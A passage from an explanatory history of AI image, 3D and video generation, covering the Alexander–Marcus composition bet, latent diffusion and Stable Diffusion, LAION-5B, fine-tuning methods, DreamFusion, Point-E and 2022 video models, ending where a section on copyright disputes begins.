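| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

Alexander had claimed victory in September 2022 in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Readers objected, and when the data-labelling company Surge AI had its raters check, they accepted only the cat in a top hat. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, later counted four correct where Alexander counted three. The result was clearer in 2025, when GPT-4o got all five on the first try and Gwern, the writer both bettors had named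 as judge, ruled for Alexander.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but disputed that AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data. GPT-4o also failed four times in a row on a new prompt for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

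Both are partly right. GPT-4o also failed on Alexander's own harder prompt, which asked for a fox in lipstick with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. But memorised prompts can't explain all of the progress, because the models also improved on requests outside the bet. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, a July 2025 retest of older prompts, reports that ChatGPT correctly drew a violin with no bridge. In November 2024 it had drawn the bridge all three times.

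### The same problems in 2025 and 2026

Image models have improved most at spelling. Fortune reported in *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) that Google's Nano Banana Pro went viral that November partly because it rendered text in pictures cleanly. In *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), the best model listed scores 98.80 on a test of long English texts and 94.80 on one with several pieces of text per picture.

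Image models took longer to draw a horse riding an astronaut. In June 2025, Marcus found in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 was much better at text but failed at this prompt in four tries. By April 2026, ChatGPT Images 2.0 could draw a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle, as shown in a picture Willison (2026) posted on his blog. The model also added an unrequested road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026), the model works through the request before it starts the picture. Alexander had guessed in 2025 that this kind of planning would solve the problem.

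Tests of composition have had to get harder. GenEval, from 2023, automatically checks six skills. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 1 scored 0.85 for counting and 0.75 for position, but only 0.61 for attaching attributes to the right objects, which was also DALL·E 2's weakness. By May 2026, *EPIC* (2026) described GenEval as largely saturated, and GenEval's automatic judge was marking some correct pictures wrong. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* reports a score of 81.00 for GPT Image 2 on GenEval2, the harder successor.

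## 2022: Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and public use

OpenAI and Google kept their best image models private, and few outsiders could afford to build their own. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the most powerful diffusion models took 150 to 1,000 days on one V100 graphics card. Generating 50,000 pictures, the usual number for calculating an FID score, took about five days on a newer A100 card, or nearly nine seconds per picture. Their method, latent diffusion, reduced the computation enough that by August 2022 a text-to-image model could run on a home computer.

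### Diffusion on a compressed picture

Much of the data in a photograph records detail that people hardly notice, such as the exact grain of a wall, but a diffusion model that works on pixels has to process all of it at every step. Rombach and colleagues, at universities in Munich and Heidelberg, used a separate network, an autoencoder, to handle this detail. It compresses the pictures, and the diffusion model only learns to generate the compressed codes. The autoencoder closely follows VQGAN, which three members of the team had built a year earlier. It needs training only once and can then be used with any number of diffusion models.

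The diffusion model trains as in DDPM, except that the program adds noise to the code z instead of to the pixels:

loss = ‖ε − predicted noise(z_t, t, prompt)‖²

To make a picture, the program starts from a random code, removes the noise step by step, and runs the decoder once at the end. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion's code for it is a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position, or 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer.

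Rombach and colleagues tested how much compression works best. They trained models on ImageNet with the pictures' width and height shrunk by a factor of 1 (uncompressed pixels), 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Each model had the same number of weights and training steps and ran on one A100. After 2 million steps, the factor-8 model's FID was 38 points lower (better) than the pixel model's. The factor-2 model also learned slowly, while the factor-32 model's pictures soon stopped improving because the autoencoder had discarded too much detail. The pixel model might have caught up with more training, but the researchers wanted to avoid that extra training.

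With classifier-free guidance, the best latent diffusion model on ImageNet had a better FID than Dhariwal and Nichol's guided model (3.60 against 4.59) and fewer weights (400 million against 608 million). It also matched BigGAN-deep's precision of 0.87 while covering much more of the data, with a recall of 0.48 against 0.28. Latent diffusion did worse on bedroom images, with an FID of 2.95 against 1.90 for a pixel-based model with twice the weights and at least four times the training.

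### Cross-attention

In alignDRAW and AttnGAN, parts of the picture could already give different weights to different words. Latent diffusion does this with cross-attention, a standard part of transformers, in many layers of the U-Net:

1. A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers.
2. From each token's list, the layer computes two shorter lists, a key and a value.
3. From the activations at each position in the picture, it computes a query.
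4. It multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds up the products. A high total means that the token matters at that position.
5. As in alignDRAW, it turns the totals into weights, and the position receives the weighted average of the values.

As a formula, with all the queries in Q, the keys in K and the values in V,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) V,

where d is the length of a key and softmax is the step that turns totals into weights. Suppose that d is 4 and that one position's query scores 6 with "red" and 2 with "hat". Dividing by √4 gives 3 and 1, and the weights are 88% and 12%. Without the division they would be 98% and 2%. Longer keys give larger totals, so without it nearly all the weight would usually go to a single token.

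Cross-attention works with any input that a network can encode as a sequence of vectors. Rombach and colleagues also used it to generate images from layouts that mark where each object should go. Their text-to-image model had 1.45 billion weights, and its FID on COCO was 12.63 with guidance and 23.31 without. GLIDE, more than three times as large, scored 12.24.

### What the compression loses

Stable Diffusion compresses images so that four numbers represent each patch of 8 by 8 pixels, which contains 192 pixel values. A face 200 pixels wide covers 625 patches and gets 2,500 numbers. A face 40 pixels wide covers only 25 patches, so 100 numbers have to describe the eyes, nose and mouth. The decoder fills in the rest with plausible texture, which works for leaves, but people notice a misplaced eye. Small lettering has the same problem, since a letter 8 pixels wide gets about four numbers.

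The autoencoder can't explain all of Stable Diffusion's failures. *Stable Diffusion v1-1*, the model's documentation on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the lossy autoencoder as one limitation. Others are that the model cannot render legible text, may draw people badly, and struggles with prompts such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere. Large letters on a sign should survive the autoencoder's compression, so at least some of the spelling errors came from the diffusion model or the text encoder.

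Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, although Google had found that a large language model worked better on hard prompts. Size is a likely reason for the choice. The text encoder in Google's Imagen had 4.6 billion weights, which take up about 18 gigabytes at four bytes each, more than most home graphics cards could hold. According to CompVis, the research group that published the code, Stable Diffusion's U-Net has 860 million weights, or about 3.4 gigabytes.

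### Almost six billion captioned pictures

The training pictures came from LAION, a non-profit organisation that builds open datasets. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, described how they collected them:

1. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt text, the description that a screen reader reads out to blind users.
2. A program sorted the descriptions into English, other languages and no clear language.
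3. About 300 small rented machines downloaded the images. Each handled 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes, a pace at which 50 billion images would take four to six months.
4. The team dropped descriptions under five characters, image files under 5 kilobytes, and duplicates.
5. CLIP compared each image with its description. The team kept English pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.28 and other pairs with at least 0.26.

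The CLIP filter removed around 90% of about 50 billion images, leaving 5.85 billion. Of these, 2.32 billion had English descriptions, 2.26 billion had descriptions in more than 100 other languages, and the rest had short texts such as product names. The dataset holds web addresses and descriptions, not the pictures themselves. Rombach and colleagues had trained their text-to-image model on an earlier release, LAION-400M.

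The filter removed pictures that CLIP could not match to their descriptions, so the LAION dataset probably inherited CLIP's blind spots. CLIP also helped choose the pictures for the last stage of Stable Diffusion's training. LAION built a small model on top of CLIP to predict how attractive people would find a picture, using ratings from Stable Diffusion's early testers. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion*, version 1.4 trained on pictures selected this way for its final 225,000 steps. The polished look of its images therefore partly reflects the taste of a fairly small group.

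Schuhmann and colleagues labelled offensive pictures in the dataset instead of deleting them, so that researchers could study them. Their detector flagged about 3% of the dataset as sexual content. They advised using the dataset in its current state only for academic research, but Stable Diffusion was already in public use when they published this advice in October 2022. Many artists later objected to the use of their pictures.

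### Four systems open to the public

DALL·E mini, a small imitation of DALL·E, was the first of the new text-to-image systems to reach a mass audience. Boris Dayma, a machine-learning engineer in Houston, started it in the summer of 2021 at an event run by Hugging Face and Google. The project's report, *DALL·E mini*, describes a transformer with 0.4 billion weights, 1/27 as many as DALL·E, that predicts 256 VQGAN tokens from a caption. The team trained it on 15 million image-caption pairs for three days on one of Google's TPU machines, which would have cost less than $200. Faces came out badly, partly because the team used a VQGAN trained on ImageNet, which has few pictures of people.

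Dayma kept improving the model, and it went viral in late May and June 2022. He told Al-Sibai, in *The Creator of That Viral Image Generating AI*, that he particularly liked fake wildlife-camera pictures, such as one of teddy bears. The Decoder's *DALL-E Mini becomes Craiyon and hopefully the confusion stops now* gives Hugging Face's figure of up to 50,000 images a day. According to Weights & Biases' *Craiyon Image Generator From Text*, each request took about two and a half minutes, and Dayma renamed the model Craiyon because OpenAI asked him to.

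OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 in stages. In April 2022 it admitted 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. From May it admitted 1,000 people a week (OpenAI, 2022). On 20 July it began inviting a million people from the waiting list and charging for heavier use (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). Users got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy 115 more for $15. OpenAI ended the waiting list on 28 September (PetaPixel, *AI Image Generator DALL-E is Now Available to Everyone*, 2022).

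Midjourney, a company with about ten employees, opened in July. Its head, David Holz, had earlier founded Leap Motion. Vice reported that Holz let everyone in for 24 hours to test the servers, and that a fully open beta followed two days later. Users typed prompts into Discord, a chat service, and a bot replied with pictures. The Decoder's *Midjourney* lists 25 free prompts, then 200 a month for $10. That is 5 cents per prompt, compared with 13 cents for DALL·E 2. The company tuned its model for attractive, artistic pictures more than for realism. One setting controlled how much of its own style the model added, and at high values the model began to ignore the prompt. Midjourney published neither its training data nor its methods.

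Patrick Esser at Runway, Robin Rombach in Munich and the start-up Stability AI created Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained the model on its cluster of 4,000 A100 cards. The company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reported that more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day. Just over a thousand researchers received the model in mid-August, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), and the public release followed on 22 August. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, and its licence allowed commercial use. A week later, Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the difference from DALL·E was that "they released the whole thing".

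Stable Diffusion included a safety classifier that removed unwanted images, but anyone running their own copy could switch it off. The model also lacked the filters that stopped DALL·E 2 from depicting public figures, which caused controversy before the public release.

| System | Open to everyone | What a user needed | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E mini | 2021, popular from May 2022 | Web browser | Up to 50,000 images a day |
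| Midjourney | July 2022 | Discord account | Several hundred thousand customers, millions of images a day |
| Stable Diffusion | 22 August 2022 | Graphics card with 6.9 GB of memory, or Stability AI's website | 1.7 million images a day from over 10,000 testers |
| DALL·E 2 | 28 September 2022 | Web browser | 1.5 million users and over 2 million images a day in September |

By 3 November, OpenAI counted more than 3 million DALL·E users and 4 million images a day (*DALL·E API now available in public beta*, 2022). The Midjourney figures come from Holz, who told an interviewer that the service ran on about 10,000 servers and was already profitable (The Decoder, *Midjourney CEO*). The companies counted different things, so the figures don't show which system was most popular. Stability AI's number covers only the test period, and nobody could count the pictures people later made on their own computers.

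### What people did with the weights

People could download Stable Diffusion and change any part of it, while DALL·E 2 and Midjourney users could do only what the companies' software offered. The released code also included an image-to-image mode, which encodes an existing picture, adds enough noise to bring it partway through the diffusion process, and denoises it from there with a prompt. With 50 steps and a strength of 0.6, the program skips the first 20 steps and runs the last 30. Diffusion models form large shapes first, so skipping the early steps keeps the picture's composition. A user could paint a few crude hills and get a detailed landscape with the hills in the same places.

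Inpainting, which redraws a selected area and was also available in GLIDE, works on the code too. Each position in the code covers 8 by 8 pixels, so the selection can't be finer than that. The decoder also slightly alters the rest of the picture unless the program pastes the original pixels back. Rombach and colleagues had trained a dedicated inpainting model, and people preferred its results to those of LaMa, a specialised system, in 68% of comparisons.

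Neither method could show a particular person's cat in a new scene, because no prompt describes one cat exactly. Two methods from August 2022 addressed this with a handful of photographs. Textual Inversion, from *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022), invents a new word. A text encoder begins by looking up a list of numbers for each token. Textual Inversion adds one entry, written S*, and keeps every weight in the model frozen. The program adds noise to a photograph of the cat, has the model predict the noise for the prompt "a photo of S*", and uses the gradient to adjust only the new entry:

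best entry = the one that minimises the average of ‖ε − predicted noise(z_t, t, "a photo of S*")‖²

Textual Inversion keeps the network frozen, as Simonyan and colleagues did in 2013, but adjusts the embedding of a new word instead of the pixels of an image. In Stable Diffusion this embedding has 768 numbers, so it fits in a file of about 3 kilobytes that people can easily share. The new word, written S*, can then be used in ordinary prompts such as "S* in a spacesuit". But it can only represent something the model can already draw, so exact markings and shapes are often lost.

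DreamBooth, which Google researchers introduced in *DreamBooth* (2022), retrains the model itself on three to five photographs. It pairs each one with a rare marker word and the name of the general class, such as "a [V] dog". On its own this soon damages the model. *The Big Data Myth* (2023) describes the danger that a model learns to draw a specific person and forgets what people in general look like. DreamBooth therefore also trains on pictures of ordinary dogs that the original model made, with the caption "a dog":

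loss = ‖ε − predicted noise for "a [V] dog"‖² + λ × ‖ε′ − predicted noise for "a dog"‖²

Here ε and ε′ are the noise added to the two kinds of picture, and λ sets how strongly training preserves the model's ability to draw ordinary dogs. Google had developed the method on its private models, but volunteers adapted it to Stable Diffusion within weeks. Each training run produces a complete new model of several gigabytes and requires a powerful graphics card.

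LoRA, a technique from language models, reduced both costs. It keeps the original weights W and learns only a small change:

new W = W + A × B

If W is a 768 by 768 table, it has 589,824 entries. If A is 768 by 4 and B is 4 by 768, the program trains and stores only 6,144 numbers, 96 times fewer. *From Pampas to Pixels* (2024) describes ready-made scripts for DreamBooth and LoRA in Hugging Face's Diffusers library. It also reports fine-tuning such models on the heritage of the gaúchos, the horsemen of southern Brazil, a subject probably poorly represented in a model trained mostly on English captions.

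Kim (2026) recalls in *AI Image Generation 2026* that other people quickly built software around Stable Diffusion, including interfaces such as Automatic1111 and ComfyUI and add-ons such as ControlNet, which makes a picture follow a given outline or pose. The model's openness also helped people who wanted to do harm. A few photographs were enough to teach it a real person's face, and Rombach and colleagues had already warned that faked images harm women in particular.

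### Open and closed models in late 2026

The strongest image models are still closed. The AI Bench reported in mid-2026 that the top five models in the Artificial Analysis ranking, which is based on people's votes, were all closed. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 led with 1338 points, and the best open-weight model had 1184. By the Elo formula used for GLIDE, people would prefer GPT Image 2 to that model in about 71% of comparisons. On 19 November, EconoTimes' *SenseNova U1 Pro Places Sixth in Both Design Arena Image Rankings* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT Image 2.x models were still ahead of the best Chinese model. On Arena, a separate voting site, ByteDance's newly listed Seedream 5.5 was the highest-ranked Chinese model in late November, in 11th place, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

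Several open models have come out since the Artificial Analysis comparison. Rombach, Blattmann and Esser went on to found Black Forest Labs, which announced a model with 5.6 billion weights on 15 October (*FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026). In the company's own tests, it beat larger open models and two closed ones, Ideogram V4.5 and the company's own FLUX.2 pro, but these results don't show much about the gap between it and GPT Image 2. Another open model makes 4K pictures in roughly 10 seconds (gen-ai.news, *MiniMax H3-Image*, 2026).

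FLUX 3 Image Klein accepts up to ten reference pictures along with the prompt, and Midjourney's *Edit Model* accepts four. A user can now supply pictures of a particular cat instead of training the model on them, which covers much of what Textual Inversion and DreamBooth were for. Open models can now also produce legible text. According to the University of Virginia's *Image Generation Guide*, FLUX.2 renders text cleanly, and a language model replaced CLIP as its text encoder. FLUX.2 is also far larger than its predecessor, so the new encoder may not be the only reason for the improvement.

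Open weights now often come with tighter conditions than in 2022. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 has 7 billion weights and runs on home graphics cards, but commercial users need a separate licence, according to a September 2026 report on gen-ai.news. Nvidia released its first text-to-image model in November 2026 for non-commercial research and evaluation only. The model predicts image tokens one at a time, while most widely used open models still rely on diffusion (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*).

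## September–December 2022: text-to-3D and text-to-video

Stable Diffusion and its rivals had learned from billions of captioned pictures, but nobody had collected captioned videos or 3D objects on a comparable scale. WebVid, a public video dataset, held about 10 million captioned clips, which Villegas, Moraldo and colleagues considered too few for videos of arbitrary subjects in *Phenaki* (2022). 3D data was scarcer still, and most 3D generators could make only one kind of object, such as cars, chairs or human faces. In late 2022, researchers at Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI got around the shortage by reusing image models. An image model had already learned what a corgi looks like, so the remaining problem was making its pictures consistent from every angle, or from one frame to the next.

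### Neural radiance fields

Anyone who wants to improve a 3D scene by gradients needs a way of storing it that can change smoothly. Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF*, stored each scene in the weights of a small neural network, called a neural radiance field or NeRF. The network receives the position of a point in space and the direction of view, and returns a colour and a density, which says how opaque the scene is there. To compute one pixel, the program sends a ray from the camera through that pixel, queries the network at many points along the ray, and blends the answers:

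pixel colour = Σ T_i × α_i × c_i

Here c_i is the colour at point i, α_i is the share of light that the scene blocks there, and T_i is the share that gets past all the earlier points. If a ray crosses a red haze that blocks 60% of the light and then hits a solid blue wall, the pixel is 60% red and 40% blue.

Mildenhall and colleagues trained a new network for each scene, using photographs taken from known camera positions (100 of them for a drum kit). They used backpropagation through the blending formula to adjust the weights until the rendered views matched the photographs. The program could then render the scene from new angles. Because the method needed photographs to match, it could only reconstruct things that already existed.

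### Dream Fields: CLIP as the judge

In December 2021, Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues, in *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*, trained a NeRF with CLIP instead of photographs. Their program starts from a random NeRF, then repeatedly renders it from a random angle and adjusts its weights to raise CLIP's similarity score between the image and a caption. Artists had used the same loop with VQGAN in place of the NeRF. All the views come from the same network, so the object stays consistent as the camera moves around it.

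CLIP alone produced poor objects, with half-transparent matter floating near the camera and filling the view. Jain and colleagues therefore rewarded transparency, up to the point where 88% of the light passed through the scene, and put random backgrounds such as noise and checkerboards behind the object during training. They also had to move the camera all the way around, because a narrow range of angles produced flat objects like billboards.

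To measure the results, they had a second CLIP model look at a rendered view and pick its caption from a set of 153. It picked correctly 31% of the time for a basic NeRF and 68% for the best version of Dream Fields, against 77% for the captions' real photographs. Scores were much higher when the same CLIP model both guided the objects and judged them, reaching 93.5%, compared with 79.1% for real photographs. Some of the objects had odd anatomy, such as snails with eye stalks growing out of their shells. Patterns could also repeat on several sides, since the program used the same caption for every angle.

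### DreamFusion and score distillation

In September 2022, Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, replaced CLIP with Imagen, Google's text-to-image diffusion model. They used only its first stage, which makes pictures 64 pixels wide, and changed none of its weights. Their method, score distillation sampling, repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a random camera position and light, and renders a 64 by 64 view of the NeRF.
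2. It picks a random noise level and adds noise to the view.
3. Imagen receives the noisy view and the prompt, and predicts the noise.
4. The program subtracts the noise it really added from the prediction, and uses the difference to adjust the NeRF's weights.

As a formula, the gradient for the weights θ is

average over t and ε of w(t) × ( ε̂(z_t, y, t) − ε ) × ∂x/∂θ,

where x is the rendered view, ε the added noise, z_t the noisy view at noise level t, y the prompt and ε̂ Imagen's prediction with guidance. The factor w(t) sets how much each noise level counts, and ∂x/∂θ says how the view changes when the weights change.

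The example pixel from DDPM had a value of 0.8 and added noise of −0.5. A predicted noise of −0.4 implied a darker pixel, 0.725. The difference, −0.4 − (−0.5) = 0.1, is positive, and the program moves against the gradient, so the pixel becomes slightly darker.

The exact gradient of the ordinary diffusion loss also includes the derivative of Imagen's prediction with respect to its input. Poole and colleagues found that this factor takes a lot of computation and is poorly conditioned at low noise levels, and that the full loss did not produce realistic pictures even without any 3D. Leaving the factor out solved the problem. It also meant that the program never had to backpropagate through Imagen, whereas DeepDream and the CLIP loop had to backpropagate through their frozen networks. Poole and colleagues also proved that the shortened formula is the exact gradient of a weighted Kullback–Leibler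 divergence between the distribution of noisy versions of the rendered view and the distribution Imagen had learned.

Other changes dealt with the shape. The program adds "front view", "side view", "back view" or "overhead view" to the prompt to match the camera angle. In some steps it also renders the object without colour, lit from one side. Without these steps, it could satisfy the prompt "a squirrel" with a flat surface with a squirrel painted on it. Generating one object took 15,000 steps and about an hour and a half on four of Google's chips.

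Poole and colleagues compared DreamFusion with the published Dream Fields and with a version they rebuilt on their own improved NeRF. The table shows how often a CLIP model picked the right caption, first from ordinary views and then from views without colour, which show only the shape.

| Method | Colour views | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 77.1% | – |
| Dream Fields, as published | 68.3% | – |
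| Dream Fields, rebuilt | 78.6% | 1.3% |
| DreamFusion | 75.1% | 42.5% |

On colour images, DreamFusion scored higher than the published Dream Fields but lower than the rebuilt version, which also outscored real photographs. That comparison favours Dream Fields, because it was guided by a CLIP model closely related to the one used for scoring. The shape scores are more informative. Without colour, CLIP could hardly tell what the rebuilt Dream Fields objects were, so most of their content must have been in the colour.

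DreamFusion's colours were oversaturated, its surfaces were too smooth, and different random starts gave almost the same object. Poole and colleagues attributed the sameness to their loss, which favours the most typical pictures. The method also needed extremely strong guidance (w = 100). At that strength, if a network predicts noise of 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the guided prediction is 10.3. Such large values probably contribute to the garish colours. Imagen's remedy, rescaling extreme pixel values, did not fix the colours in 3D.

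DreamFusion's best-known fault is producing animals with several faces. Imagen scores each view separately, so a dog with a face on every side can look convincing from any angle. In one test, a stripped-down version without the prompt words describing the camera angle made a bulldog with several faces, yet its objects got the best caption scores when rendered in plain colour. Adding the words helped, but some scenes still ended up painted on a single flat surface.

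### Magic3D and Point-E

By the end of 2022, two systems had addressed DreamFusion's low resolution and long running time. *Magic3D* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2022) splits the work into two stages. The first takes 15 minutes and resembles DreamFusion but uses a faster kind of NeRF. The second converts the result into a mesh, the surface of small triangles that games and films use. It then refines the mesh for 25 minutes with Stable Diffusion, using views 512 pixels wide, including close-ups.

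Lin and colleagues at Nvidia showed people objects for 397 prompts from DreamFusion's website, and 61.7% preferred Magic3D's overall, with 66.0% favoring it for detail and 58.3% for realism. The team also described Magic3D as twice as fast, at 40 minutes per object, but ran it on eight graphics cards. That makes 5.3 card-hours, against 6 chip-hours for DreamFusion. If the two kinds of chip are about equally fast, as Nichol, Jun and colleagues (2022) assume in *Point-E*, most of the speed-up came from extra hardware, and Magic3D's main gain was more detail for about the same computing.

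Point-E, which OpenAI published in December, replaced the step-by-step optimisation with three diffusion models. The first, a version of GLIDE, draws the object from one angle in the style of a 3D rendering. The second turns this picture into a cloud of 1,024 points, each with a position and a colour, and the third adds points to reach 4,096. OpenAI trained the point models on several million 3D objects. The largest version took about a minute and a half per object on one V100 graphics card.

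The next table converts the computing to V100 time and shows how often a larger CLIP model picked the right caption.

| Method | Computing per object | Right caption |
|---|---|---|
| Dream Fields, rebuilt | about 200 hours | 82.9% |
| DreamFusion | about 12 hours | 79.7% |
| Point-E, largest model | 1.5 minutes | 46.8% |

Point-E used about 1/480 as much computing as DreamFusion, but its objects matched their captions far less often. CLIP matched 86.6% of GLIDE's pictures to their captions, so most of the loss came from turning a picture into an object. Given a picture of a corgi, the system might build a tall dog, and given a traffic cone, it added a second, upside-down cone underneath, where the picture showed nothing. Part of the gap came from converting the points to a surface for the test.

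Point-E still did better with a borrowed image model. A small version that worked directly from the text scored 16.2%, while one of the same size that worked from GLIDE's pictures scored 38.8%. OpenAI released the point-cloud models so people could run Point-E themselves. DreamFusion used Imagen, which Google kept private, but Poole and colleagues suggested that its method might work with other diffusion models. Magic3D's second stage used one that anyone could download.

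### Make-A-Video: motion without captions

A video model has to make each frame look good and keep the frames consistent with one another. In April 2022, *Video Diffusion Models* presented the first video results with diffusion. Its U-Net removed noise from all the frames in a fixed-length block together and trained on videos and still images at the same time.

Meta's Make-A-Video, published in September, needed no captioned videos. Singer, Polyak and colleagues (2022) first trained an image generator with the same design as DALL·E 2 on 2.3 billion captioned pictures. Only the prior, which turns the prompt into a CLIP image embedding, receives text. Singer and colleagues could therefore continue training the decoder on WebVid's 10 million clips without using their captions.

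Make-A-Video adds motion to a text-to-image model by placing a new layer after each existing one. The existing layers process each frame separately, and the new ones pass information between the same positions in different frames. Before training on video, the new layers leave their input unchanged, so the model makes 16 separate pictures that each match the prompt but do not form a continuous video. Training on clips then teaches it how frames follow one another.

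The decoder produces 16 frames of 64 by 64 pixels. Another network inserts four new frames into each of the 15 gaps, which makes 76 frames, and two more enlarge the video to 256 and then 768 pixels square. The last network handles each frame separately because processing them together would take too much memory. It starts from the same noise for every frame to limit flicker.

Singer and colleagues showed raters pairs of videos, one from Make-A-Video and one from CogVideo, a May 2022 model that predicts video tokens. On 300 prompts that people had suggested for the test, raters preferred Make-A-Video's quality 77% of the time and its match with the text 71% of the time. The results were similar on Imagen's DrawBench prompts. Raters also preferred Make-A-Video's quality to that of *Video Diffusion Models* 84% of the time, but that comparison used only 28 prompts.

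Training on videos without captions also limits what the model can learn. It cannot learn what "waving from left to right" means from captioned still pictures, because they don't show the direction of movement. Singer and colleagues left such prompts to later research.

### Imagen Video: adding frames and pixels

Google announced Imagen Video in October. Ho, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Imagen Video*, chained seven diffusion models with 11.6 billion weights in total, and gave each of them the prompt through the frozen language model T5-XXL. The first makes a tiny, jerky video, three models add frames, and three add pixels. *Dreamix* (2023), a paper on editing videos with this system, lists the stages:

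| Stage | Frames | Frames per second | Width × height |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 16 | 3 | 40 × 24 |
| Double the frames | 32 | 6 | 40 × 24 |
| Double the size | 32 | 6 | 80 × 48 |
| Quadruple the size | 32 | 6 | 320 × 192 |
| Double the frames | 64 | 12 | 320 × 192 |
| Double the frames | 128 | 24 | 320 × 192 |
| Quadruple the size | 128 | 24 | 1,280 × 768 |

The result lasts 5.3 seconds and has about 126 million pixels, 8,192 times as many as the first model's output. The first model determines what happens in the video, and the later ones add nearly all the visible detail. Each model processes its whole block of frames together, which prevents the flicker that enlarging them one by one would cause. The team could train all seven models at the same time, since none depends on the others during training.

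Imagen Video could also animate writing. In one example, autumn leaves fall on a lake and form the words "Imagen Video".

Imagen Video and Make-A-Video can be compared only indirectly. Girdhar et al. tested Emu Video, a later Meta model, against both, and raters preferred its quality to Imagen Video's 81% of the time and to Make-A-Video's 96% of the time. By the Elo formula, Imagen Video would be about 300 points ahead of Make-A-Video and win roughly 85% of direct comparisons, though this is a rough estimate.

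### Phenaki: a video that follows a story

Phenaki, another Google system from October 2022, was designed to generate longer videos rather than sharper ones. It turns video into tokens, as DALL·E did with pictures. Its encoder compresses the first frame on its own, then uses one token for each patch spanning several frames, which takes at least 40% fewer tokens than encoding every frame separately. Each token depends only on its own frames and earlier ones, so the encoder accepts a video of any length, including a single still picture.

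A transformer then generates the tokens, starting with all of them hidden and predicting them all at once. The program keeps some of the predictions and hides the rest, and the transformer predicts the hidden tokens again. This takes 12 to 48 rounds, far fewer than the thousands needed to predict the tokens one at a time.

To make a longer video, Phenaki encodes the last few frames it has made and continues from them, with the same prompt or a new one. Villegas and colleagues gave it four prompts in a row, in which a teddy bear swims in the ocean, goes under water and keeps swimming among colourful fish, and then a panda swims under water. The teddy bear turned into the panda without a cut. Phenaki could make videos minutes long, although it was trained on clips of 1.4 seconds at 8 frames per second.

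The team used about 15 million captioned videos and 450 million captioned pictures, and found a trade-off between them. A model trained only on videos produced more convincing motion, with a Fréchet video distance (FID's counterpart for video, where lower is better) of 169, against 240 for one trained on equal numbers of pictures and videos. The mixed model followed prompts better and could generate things missing from the videos, such as pencil drawings. Villegas and colleagues noted that there was no established test for text-to-video, which made fair comparisons with rival systems difficult.

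### What the video systems could not do

All three systems made silent videos, and none could tell a long story with consistent characters and places. Imagen Video's clips were limited to 5.3 seconds. Make-A-Video's 76 frames would last about three seconds at its frame rate, and Singer and colleagues listed longer videos with several scenes as future work. Phenaki could keep extending a video, but it generated each new part from only the prompt and the last few frames, so it had no record of what a character looked like once they had left the picture.

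The public could not use any of the three systems, so most people saw them only through clips that Meta and Google put online. Singer and colleagues described CogVideo as the only public model that could make videos from arbitrary text without further training.

### Video and 3D in 2026

Video models can now generate sound together with the picture, as Google's Veo 3 has done since May 2025. Length and consistency remain difficult, and Shirvani (2026) names coherence over long stretches, control of motion and the amount of computing as the main obstacles. *BioVid* (2026) points out a related weakness in Phenaki's approach, which makes videos longer when the user adds or extends prompts but doesn't teach the model how long an action naturally lasts.

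Doubling a video's width and height gives a standard transformer four times as many patches and 16 times as many pairs of patches to process. *HiStream* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation needed by removing most of the noise at low resolution, generating the video in chunks with a fixed amount of memory for earlier frames, and using fewer steps for later chunks. Its fastest version ran 107.5 times faster than the model it started from, with some loss of quality.

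Researchers still use score distillation to make 3D objects. *Harnessing the Power of Training-Free Techniques in Text-to-2D Generation for Text-to-3D Generation* (2025) restates DreamFusion's formula and notes that the image model, the text embedding and the way the 3D object is stored can all be swapped. *AI-powered Contextual 3D Environment Generation* (Silva and Valle de Carvalho, 2025), a review of 136 papers, found that diffusion models had become the most common basis for 3D generation. High-quality results still took a lot of computing, and the review found no standard way to fit a generated object into an existing scene, which games and films need.

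## 2022–2026: disputes over training images, copying and authorship

The public releases of 2022 started legal disputes that courts are still deciding in December 2026. One is about who, if anyone, is the author of a picture made from a prompt. The others are about whether companies were allowed to train models on people's pictures without permission, and whether the finished models contain copies of those pictures.

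### A prize at the Colorado State Fair

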